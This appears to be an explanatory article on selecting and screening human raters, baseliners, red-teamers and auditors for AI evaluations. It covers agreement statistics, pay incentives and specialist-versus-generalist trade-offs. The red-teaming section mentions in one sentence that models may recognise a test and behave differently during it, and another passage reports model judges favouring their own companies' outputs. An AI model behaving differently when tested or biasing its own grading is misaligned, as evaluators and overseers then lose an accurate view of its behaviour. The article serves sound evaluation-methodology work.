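# Choosing human raters and auditors for AI evaluations, and limiting their workloads

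## What human raters and auditors do in AI evaluation

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do, how well they do it and whether they are safe. Software can do some of this testing alone, such as checking a model's multiple-choice answers against an answer key. No such key exists for a page of medical advice or a legal memo, so developers and researchers ask people to judge them. They also use model judges, which are AI models that grade AI outputs, but they need human ratings to check those judges.

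Human evaluations often use few raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent computational linguistics papers in which people judged long passages of machine-written text. Among the papers that stated how many raters they used, the median was three. 23% of the papers did not state the number, and 29% gave no information about the raters' backgrounds.

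### The jobs

An evaluation begins with the people who write its test tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years in their occupation built the tasks from their own past work. Each produced a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work a professional would hand over. Other professionals rated the draft task's difficulty and realism and returned comments for revision. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. Careful grading cannot make up for a poorly chosen writer, because every model faces the same faulty task. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gives the example of a software engineering test whose tasks are too simple or open to cheating. Its scores may be accurate and still not measure engineering ability.

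A rater, also called a grader, receives an output and a question about it, usually with a scale or a rubric (a written account of what earns each score), and returns a judgment. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, yes-or-no judgments (26%) and choices between two outputs (22%) were the most common forms, with labelled and numerical scales close behind. The GDPval graders had a larger task, which took over an hour per comparison on average. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and wrote a justification. Removing the labels did not fully hide the source, because some models had recognisable styles; Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

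Raters who lack the knowledge for a task may all make similar errors, which can be mistaken for consensus. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify the design of 57 clinical trials. All three put most of the trials in the most common class, "parallel", and Zec and colleagues attribute this partly to the evaluators' lack of expertise in recognising rarer designs.

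Baseliners do the same task as the model, rather than giving an opinion of it, so that their work can be compared with the model's. In GDPval, the baseline was a professional's deliverable, and graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that test, to be as good as the human one or better. With weaker professionals, this figure would have been higher even though the model would have been no more capable. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls on developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions under which they worked. It also calls on developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

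Some people probe a model for failures, which is often called red-teaming. They get access to the model, sometimes before its release, and a general aim, such as finding out whether it will help with a cyberattack. They record the failures they find and the inputs that caused them. They have no fixed list of tasks, so the results depend heavily on their inventiveness and knowledge. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, outside evaluators can bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. An unsuitable red-teamer returns a short list of failures, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe. Even a good red-teamer has the problem that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

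Auditors examine the developer as well as the model. An auditor comes from outside the company, receives some access to its models, records or safety practices, and reports a conclusion. Embedded assessors are auditors who work inside the company for a period. Technical skill alone does not make someone a suitable auditor. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. An auditor without the expertise may miss a serious weakness, and one with close ties to the company may understate it, so in both cases the public receives reassurance that the evidence does not support.

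### Items, panels and loads

An item is one thing to be judged, such as one model's answer to one prompt. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, often use the word for the question put to the rater. A rating is one rater's judgment of one item on one question. The panel is the set of raters whose judgments make up an evaluation. A rater's load is the number of items assigned to them, and the cap is the largest load any rater may have. Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than others do on the same items, and leniency is the opposite.

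In a hypothetical example, an evaluator wants to know which of two chatbots gives better answers to 600 health prompts. Both chatbots answer every prompt, producing 1,200 items. Two raters judge each item, for a total of 2,400 ratings. The panel has 20 raters, each rating takes ten minutes, and the evaluator has 15 working days.

### Why percentage agreement can mislead

With two ratings per answer, the evaluator can check how often the raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same rating. Its weakness is that raters can agree often without exercising any judgment, provided that one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that raters A and B each label the same 100 health answers as acceptable or harmful, with these (also invented) results:

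| | B: acceptable | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, or 90%. But each of them labels 90% of the answers acceptable. Two people who handed out labels at those rates without reading anything would both choose "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both choose "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used correction for this, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

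κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than expected by chance. If both raters had labeled half the set acceptable and half harmful, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

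Gaps like this between raw agreement and kappa are common in published work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, cites a dataset with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, and finds that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The average gap was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench but 10.2 on another test, RewardBench, so readers cannot estimate kappa by subtracting a fixed amount from raw agreement.

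Kappa can be very low when nearly all the items belong to one class, because it estimates chance agreement from the labels that raters used. Zec and colleagues found 84.2% agreement but a kappa of 0.042 when three evaluators recorded whether each trial randomised individuals or communities, and almost every trial randomised individuals. On a more evenly divided question, whether a trial was of good quality, raw agreement was similar (87.1%), but kappa was 0.735. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that raters may choose the common label because they correctly recognise it, and that kappa does not account for that expertise.

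Zec and colleagues recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and never puts it above 50%. For the table above, AC1 is 0.88, twice the value of kappa. Both values are correct, but readers could judge the panel very differently depending on which one they see. The counts are more informative, because the rare label is usually the one that matters in a safety test. Of the 15 answers that at least one rater called harmful, both raters called only five harmful. An evaluator who publishes the full table lets readers see this and compute whichever statistic they prefer.

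The verbal grades that often accompany kappa deserve little weight. Landis and Koch's scale labels 0.44 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", but *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called these guidelines arbitrary. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of papers with more than one rater reported any measure of agreement. Their own paper gives two sets of figures for agreement on yes-or-no questions, 81% with a kappa of 0.51 in one place and 73% with a kappa of 0.54 in another.

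High agreement also does not show that the raters are right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, which is agreement with another rater, from validity, which is agreement with a trusted standard. In a study by Sachdeva and Boudol, nine language models rated social media comments for hatefulness. The models agreed well on the question about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance). Yet the question's five response options did not work as an ordered scale, because a step to a stronger response did not consistently require a more hateful comment.

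### Three sources of error

An agreement figure shows how much raters differ but not why. For one rating on a numerical scale, the difference has three possible sources:

rating = quality of the item − severity of the rater + this rater's particular view of this item + variation from day to day

Severity is the most dangerous of these when the work is unevenly divided. If a harsh rater sees mostly answers from the first chatbot and a lenient one mostly answers from the second, the second will look better even if the two are equal. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for this effect in ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters, who scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. They used the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates severity together with quality:

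log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a summary receives score k rather than the score just below it. Those odds rise with the quality of the summary (θ) and fall with the strictness of the question (δ), the severity of the rater (ρ) and the height of the step between the two scores (τₖ), which may differ from rater to rater. If one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 4 or a 3, a rater with the same steps who is one unit more severe will choose the 4 about 27% of the time when deciding between those two scores.

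On raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the AI models, but after the adjustment two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its scores from a rater who was severe and tended to score near the middle of the scale. The change in ranking is good evidence that rater severity can matter, but weaker evidence about which model was best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of their statistical model that also included the source of each summary, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

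The second source of disagreement remains even when two raters are equally severe. One may approve of a chatbot sending a user with chest pain straight to hospital while the other finds the answer alarmist, and their positions may be reversed on a question about sleeping pills. Their average scores can match exactly, so adjusting for severity will not remove the disagreement. Some of it may come from unclear instructions, which the evaluator can fix, and some from real differences of opinion about what a good answer is. Mei and colleagues warn that agreement statistics mix the two.

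The same rater may score the same answer differently on Monday and on Thursday. This is variation around a stable standard, whereas drift is a change in the standard itself over time. An evaluator can detect this variation only by giving some raters the same item twice, preferably far enough apart that they don't remember their first rating. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a template for documenting human evaluations, ask researchers to record agreement within raters as well as between them.

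Without such repeats, the second and third sources cannot be separated, however much data there is. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, but it has only one score for each combination of conditions, so it has to treat the most specific interaction and pure error as a single residual. In the health example, two people rate each answer, but neither rates it twice, so the evaluator likewise cannot tell whether a disagreement would persist if they rated it again.

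Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, divides the variation in scores among such sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essays by separating the effects of the writer, the task, the rater and their combinations. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) puts AI models in the writers' place. When every rater scores every model, the reliability of the comparison between models is

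G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ᵣ / n)

where σ²ₘ is the true variation among models, σ²ᵣ the residual variation (the second and third sources together) and n the number of raters. If the two variations are equal, one rater gives a reliability of 0.5 and four raters give 0.8. The coefficient also falls when the models are nearly alike. In that study one measure of safety had a reliability of only 0.60 because almost all the models scored near the top, and not because the raters disagreed unusually often.

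The formula leaves out severity because a harsh rater who scores every model lowers all their scores equally. If raters score different models, the formula must include severity, and giving each rater more items does not average it out, though it does reduce the effect of the other two sources of variation. Asking the same rater to judge the same item again reduces only the day-to-day variation, so an extra rating is usually more useful if it comes from a different person.

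## Recruiting and screening raters

An evaluator can recruit raters in seven steps: define who should judge, find candidates, check their credentials, test them, train them, pay them for a trial batch, and admit or reject them. Each step catches some unsuitable people and misses others. OpenAI's GDPval is a useful example because Patwardhan and colleagues describe most of these steps, and its experts still often disagreed.

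### Defining the population and finding candidates

OpenAI required its recruits to have experience in the specific occupation and sector it was testing, as defined by O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. A definition like this stops an evaluator from settling for whoever is available, but the evaluator may still define the wrong population.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, show how much the choice of people can matter. Most of them work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They timed maintainers of one of METR's code repositories and outside contractors on five real problems from it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes were ready to use. Five problems are too few to give a precise ratio, but the human baseline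 clearly depended on whether the people already knew the code.

In the health example, the evaluator might choose clinicians, who can tell whether the advice is medically sound, or patients, who can tell whether they would understand it. The evaluator has to settle the question before choosing the people. (The next section discusses when specialists are worth their cost.)

Candidates may come from an open call, a freelance marketplace, an expert network or referrals from current panel members. Referrals are quick, but they tend to bring in people with similar training, who may make the same mistakes. OpenAI's experts came from companies of different sizes and from a range of locations and sub-specialties, with at least five qualified people per occupation. Even a varied pool contains only people who want this kind of work and have time for it.

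OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks to the full set. At that rate, an evaluator who wants 20 raters for the health study would need more than 200 applicants, so recruitment could easily take longer than the 15 days of rating.

### Checking credentials

OpenAI required at least four years of professional experience and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates then had to pass a video interview and a background check.

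A résumé check removes people who have never done the job. An interview can expose someone who cannot explain the work on their résumé, and a background check can expose a false history. None of these shows whether a person reads carefully or applies a rubric as written. Candidates may also have been promoted for other skills, such as managing people. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this screening for the experts who wrote the tasks. They describe the graders only as additional experts from the relevant occupation, so the graders may not all have passed the same checks.

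To find out whether credentials predict good rating, an evaluator would have to give the same test to candidates with and without them and compare the scores. A project that admits only people with the credential can't make this comparison. Three projects that asked qualified people to act as baseliners offer indirect evidence. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals on software tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave biologists three tasks that combine biology and programming, such as writing code for a robot that handles liquids. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

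| Project | Baseliners | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average | 286 successes in about 460 attempts at one set of tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | A doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python | Mean scores of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks, where 1 is perfect |
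| Sehwag and colleagues | 74.4% with doctorates, assigned to tasks by subject | About 20% of predictions correct |

Liu and colleagues checked résumés against requirements that closely fitted the tasks, but their baseliners still made errors in both biological reasoning and programming. Judging a task is different from doing it, though, and a biologist who fails to write a working robot script in five hours may still recognise a bad one. These results are a reason to test even qualified candidates, but they do not show that unqualified candidates would rate equally well.

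Matching people to subjects is also difficult. Sehwag and colleagues describe their assignment process as rigorous, but their assignment table lists zoology among the baseliners' fields for both optics and particle physics. The baseliners were still most accurate in physics (26%) and least accurate in chemistry (9%). The AI models also did worst in chemistry on average, so question difficulty probably explains more of this difference than the matching does.

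The SciPredict baseliners were much better at knowing which questions they could answer. They rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. An evaluator could therefore let raters mark items as outside their knowledge and send those items to someone else.

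### Testing and training

OpenAI gave its experts training and a quiz. A quiz can check what candidates know before training or whether they understood the instructions afterward. Its length and mix of questions determine what it can detect.

Suppose that candidates for the health study label 20 answers as acceptable or harmful, and that 16 correct labels are enough to pass. If a candidate labels each answer correctly with probability p, the chance of passing is

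P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 labels are correct. A candidate who guesses passes less than 1% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time. But a mediocre candidate, who is right 70% of the time, still passes about 24% of the time. If half the candidates are mediocre and half are good, one in five of those who pass will be mediocre. Doubling the test to 40 answers, with a pass mark of 32, reduces this to about one in ten.

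The test also needs enough harmful answers. If 18 of the 20 are acceptable, a candidate who labels everything acceptable scores 18 and passes comfortably without recognising either harmful answer. This is the weakness of percentage agreement again.

The answer key for a screening test can also be wrong. If the clinician who wrote it is unusually cautious, the test will favour cautious candidates and reject some whose judgment is equally good. The panel members will then agree with each other because the evaluator selected for one opinion. It is safer to test candidates on answers where several qualified people independently reached the same verdict, although this leaves out the borderline cases on which raters differ most.

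Training can correct misunderstandings that have nothing to do with expertise. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A practice round would save some of that time, which matters when a rating should take ten minutes. But training cannot supply years of clinical knowledge, and a trainer who misunderstands the rubric will pass the mistake on to every rater.

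### The paid trial and the decision

A trial batch shows how candidates do the real work without an answer key to match. OpenAI chose reviewers for the GDPval tasks in a similar way. At first, its researchers reviewed every task by hand, then trained the experts whose tasks were consistently good and promoted them to reviewers. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who mentored and promoted others, while the researchers continued to check tasks that reviewers had approved. The quality of someone's tasks is a sounder basis for promotion than a résumé, though writing good tasks and judging other people's are different skills. Letting reviewers choose reviewers can also spread one group's taste through the whole panel, which is a reason for the researchers to keep checking.

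In the health study, the evaluator might invite 24 candidates to rate the same 12 answers on a five-point scale. At ten minutes per answer, this takes two hours per candidate and 48 hours in all. Because everyone rates the same answers, the evaluator can compare average scores directly. If a candidate's scores vary by about one point around their usual level of severity, their average over 12 answers has a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29 points. The trial will probably identify someone who is one point harsher than the rest, but not someone who is 0.2 points harsher. It will also miss people who rate carefully during the two-hour trial but become careless over the next eighteen hours of work.

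The evaluator should decide the admission rule before seeing how each candidate scored the two chatbots. Otherwise the evaluator can easily find reasons to reject candidates who preferred the chatbot the evaluator likes less. Disagreement with the other candidates is a poor reason for rejection on its own, since the one who disagrees may have noticed a real problem. Asking for a short written reason with each trial rating helps to distinguish careless raters from perceptive ones.

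### How far the GDPval graders agreed

For its main results, OpenAI took three outputs from each model on each of 220 tasks and gave each output to three graders, producing 1,980 comparisons per model. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave a judgment the value 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same output,

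agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their two values. The average was 70.8%. Agreement between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, was 65.7%.

The 71% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, and a grader who called every comparison a tie would have at least 50% agreement with anyone. The experts achieved (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42 of the possible improvement over that 50%. Chance agreement is higher when most comparisons go the same way, and Patwardhan and colleagues do find the highest agreement for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. They consider kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable because the scores are ordered, though Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores.

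In another part of the study, OpenAI took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version and asked other experts from the same occupation how bad they were. In 23% of the ratings, the expert said the model's version was better. Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness, but professionals also weigh accuracy, style and format differently, and screening will not remove those differences.

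The automated grader is not almost as good as an expert, even though the two agreement figures differ by only five points. It agreed less with the experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own responses. OpenAI's averaging over many graders partly cancels out random disagreement among experts, but it does not remove a consistent preference for one company's models. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader often could not grade or was less likely to grade reliably, and it does not treat the tool as a full substitute for people.

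### What pay does to care

Liu and colleagues paid their baseliners $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours. This rewarded haste, since someone who submitted after one hour earned $200 an hour, while someone who used all five earned $40 an hour. The baseliners still do not seem to have hurried. They spent 175 hours on what appear to be 36 submissions, or nearly five hours each, including two that Liu and colleagues excluded as incomplete. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, but the time limit may partly explain them.

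METR paid baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues report that this scheme encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up early and move to tasks that promised more money. Suppose a baseliner has a 20% chance of earning a $200 bonus by working four more hours, which is an expected $10 an hour. If the next task offers an 80% chance of the same bonus in two hours, they can expect $80 an hour by abandoning the first task.

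METR's scoring software could detect when a rushed solution had failed, but nothing comparable catches a rushed rating. At $5 a rating, a rater in the health study earns $30 an hour by taking the expected ten minutes and $60 by taking five, and both sets of ratings may look plausible. Hourly pay removes this incentive, though it rewards slow work. A bonus for matching the majority would be worse, because raters could earn it by guessing what others will say.

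### What happens when only successes count

METR's baselines measure how long a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times) and leave out the failures, which are a large share of the attempts. In one place they count 286 successes among about 460 attempts at a set of software tasks called HCAST, a success rate of 62%. In another they count 286 successes among 558 attempts at HCAST and a second set, RE-Bench, combined, a rate of 51%.

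They left out the failed attempts for two reasons. Many people seemed to fail because they lacked the right expertise or gave up, perhaps from boredom or an interruption, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task is for a model. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time would also have required many more attempts per task. But the people who finish a hard task are often those who found it easiest, so leaving out the others makes the task look shorter than it is.

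Suppose ten people attempt a task. Six finish, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4 hours, and four give up but would each have finished in 8 hours. The geometric mean of the six successful times is 2 hours. With the other four included, it would be about 3.5 hours. Counting only the successes therefore credits a model that can do this task with 2 hours of human work instead of about 3.5. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which understates the models' ability, and expect it to be greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

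Counting every failure creates the opposite bias. When Kwa and colleagues measured their baseliners in the same way as the models, the humans' own time horizon (the length of task at which they succeed half the time) was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the incentives caused many of the failures. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two biases by publishing the number of failures and the time spent on each, alongside the times for successful attempts.

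### Checking that raters do not use AI

If a baseliner gets answers from a chatbot, the evaluation compares two models instead of a human and a model. Liu and colleagues told their baseliners not to use AI, and checked using the screenshot feature of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and by manually comparing submissions with AI-generated answers. METR recorded screens and audio for manual review, and Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts that had used forbidden AI tools. However, METR's data also includes RE-Bench baseliners, who were allowed to use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would achieve.

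Each method has gaps. Screen monitoring doesn't detect the use of a second device. Resemblance to a model's answer is weak evidence when both follow a published protocol, though a shared, unusual mistake is stronger evidence. Comparing submissions is also much less useful for checking raters, since a score of 4 looks the same whether a clinician or a chatbot gave it. The evaluator can also examine raters' written reasons and look for completion times too short for anyone to have read the answer.

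Undisclosed AI use could damage ratings more than baselines. If five of the 20 health raters paste the answers into one of the two chatbots being compared, that chatbot will be rating its own answers, possibly with a bias toward them. Undisclosed AI use can also raise the measured agreement between human raters and a model judge, which makes the judge look more trustworthy than it is.

### What developers report about participants

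Readers can weigh these problems only if developers describe the people involved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets two levels of disclosure for each of its criteria, a minimum and a fuller account that earns full credit. For tests that people grade or that include a human baseline, the main requirements are:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders, how they were recruited and any training |
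| Grading | Content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item and how disagreements were settled |
| Agreement | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, such as kappa |
| Baseliners | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, including likely sources of bias |
| Human results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |

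The information must appear in the developer's own report on the model, even if someone else ran the baseline and described it elsewhere. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can meet it with a badly chosen panel as long as readers can see how the panel was chosen.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria for individual evaluations, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The best-described single evaluation in the Claude report at least partly met only 11 of the 23 criteria, the best in the o3 report 11 of the 20 that applied, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. These counts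 cover every aspect of reporting, not just participants. They probably overstate how well the industry reported its evaluations, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

All three reports included a version of a virology test, but the Gemini report left out the human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the report's six chemical and biological results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers of the original report could see only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models. The added comparison needs care because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. They had to find every correct option, while the model had to pick only one.

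## When specialists are needed and when generalists will do

A specialist usually costs more than a generalist, so an evaluator with a fixed budget may have to choose between one specialist and several generalists. The better choice depends on how often each is right and on whether the generalists tend to make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of votes

Suppose that raters must decide whether a chatbot's answer is medically correct, yes or no. If each of n raters (an odd number) is right with probability p, and they err independently, the chance that the majority is right is

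P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = (n + 1)/2 to n

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 39% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

One specialist who is right 85% of the time is slightly more accurate than the majority vote of five generalists who are each right 70% of the time, but less accurate than the majority vote of seven. At $5 a rating, seven generalists cost $35 per answer. A specialist who takes ten minutes per answer costs less than that if paid under $210 an hour, but is two points less accurate. Generalists become expensive when the evaluator needs high accuracy, because matching the 94% accuracy of three specialists takes thirteen generalists.

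When generalists are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the result worse. Generalists can be wrong this often when wrong answers sound more convincing than right ones, as a fluent answer with an outdated drug dose might.

The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is often false. Suppose that 20% of the answers contain a plausible error that nine in ten generalists miss, and that generalists judge the other answers correctly 85% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right only 78% of the time instead of 84%. No number of generalists can get above 80%, because the majority will almost always be wrong about the misleading answers. The specialist at 85% is then better than a panel of generalists of any size. High agreement would not reveal the problem, since all five generalists would agree on the wrong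 verdict for 59% of the misleading answers.

Specialists can share mistakes too, for example by following the same outdated guideline.

### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers have often had both specialists and crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, assess the same outputs. In 2018, a team used the judgments of bilingual crowd workers to claim that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people without translation qualifications. It cites an earlier project, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations more generously than professionals did and corrected them very little.

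Crowd workers nevertheless remained common. They supplied about two-thirds of the judgments at the 2019 contest run by WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), fewer than half of those judgments came from workers who had passed quality control.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) then rescored translations from the 2020 contest. For each of two language pairs, they used ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people. Crowd workers and six professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which translations were human. Each segment (usually a sentence) received one crowd rating and three professional ratings.

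| Language pair | Raters | Ranks of the two standard human translations | Gap between highest and lowest average score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chinese to English | Crowd workers | 2nd and 7th | 0.28 |
| Chinese to English | Professionals | 1st and 2nd | 0.45 |
| English to German | Crowd workers | 1st and 2nd | 0.46 |
| English to German | Professionals | 1st and 2nd | 1.84 |

Like the professionals, the crowd workers ranked the two standard human translations into German first. But they gave all ten sets similar scores, so a little noise could change the order. They also ranked a deliberately free human translation into German fifth, while the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate, so a larger crowd would have the same preference.

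The rating method matters as well as the rater's occupation. In the contest's own results for Chinese to English, a human translation came last of nine. Expertise explains only part of that result, because the contest's raters compared each translation with another human translation instead of the Chinese original. For English to German, researchers and translators did the contest's rating, but its ranking still differed substantially from the professionals' ranking.

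Freitag and colleagues also had six other professionals mark and weigh every error. The two groups mostly agreed on which systems were better, but their scores for individual segments correlated at only about 0.5. Specialists may therefore be reliable enough to rank two chatbots but not to settle whether a particular answer is good.

A more recent study, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), warns that low agreement among its human raters makes it hard to test whether a model could replace one of them. It also cites a comparison of 11 language models on 20 tasks, in which the models' labels correlated more with non-experts' labels than with experts'. If an evaluator checks a model judge only against generalists, the judge may look better than it would against specialists.

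### Care without knowledge

Crowd workers are a poor test of what generalists can do, because some of them lack time or care as well as knowledge. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 answers from AI assistants. On Krippendorff's alpha, one worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320, while OpenAI's o3 model's agreement with the workers' average was 0.583. The researchers read the disagreements and tended to side with the model. They suggest the workers had too little knowledge or spent too little time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used text-labelling tasks from 14 papers and found that language models agreed with human coders more than crowd workers did (0.329 against 0.199). Both figures are low, and in three of the papers the crowd workers agreed with the coders more than the models did.

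The people tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in 2023, had more reason to be careful. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with doctorates answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled non-experts, who had web access but lacked the experts' knowledge, answered only 34% correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would yield 25%.

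Voting might still help if the non-experts' wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three options. Each wrong option would then get 22% of the votes, and a large enough group would usually choose the right one. But if 40% of non-experts favour the same wrong answer, a larger group is more likely to choose that answer.

The best models now score about 96% on the Diamond subset of GPQA, so a specialist who disagrees with one may well be the one who is wrong. Suppose that a model answers 96% of a set of questions correctly, a specialist answers 65% correctly, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it will be the specialist only about 7% of the time. (The 65% is experts' accuracy on a larger set of questions than the Diamond subset, so this example is an illustration, not a direct comparison.) A specialist who marked the model wrong whenever they disagreed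 would reject more correct answers than incorrect ones. Specialists therefore need time to check the model's reasoning and sources.

### Physicians and the people who ask

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, compare physicians with lay users on health questions. They took 7,034 medical questions, each with two AI answers and a user's choice between them, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, and from a similar public collection. Three physicians then chose between each pair. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Two physicians therefore agreed on

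0.552 + 0.448 / 3 = 0.70

or 70% of pairs on average, because one of the three possible pairings of physicians still agrees when the vote is split. Kappa was 0.47. The physicians agreed with the users' choices less often, on 60% to 64% of pairs.

These figures can be used to estimate accuracy, if each pair has one better answer and everyone errs independently. For two physicians who are each right with probability q,

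q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70

which gives q = 0.82. If a user is right with probability p and agrees with a physician 62% of the time, then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.62

and p is about 0.69. By the earlier formula, a majority of five such users would be right 82% of the time, the same as one physician.

This estimate probably overstates the users' accuracy. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. If so, the users' errors are not independent, and adding votes will help less than if they were. The estimate also treats the physicians as right by definition, even though a user who wanted a short answer and chose the shorter one was not mistaken about what they wanted.

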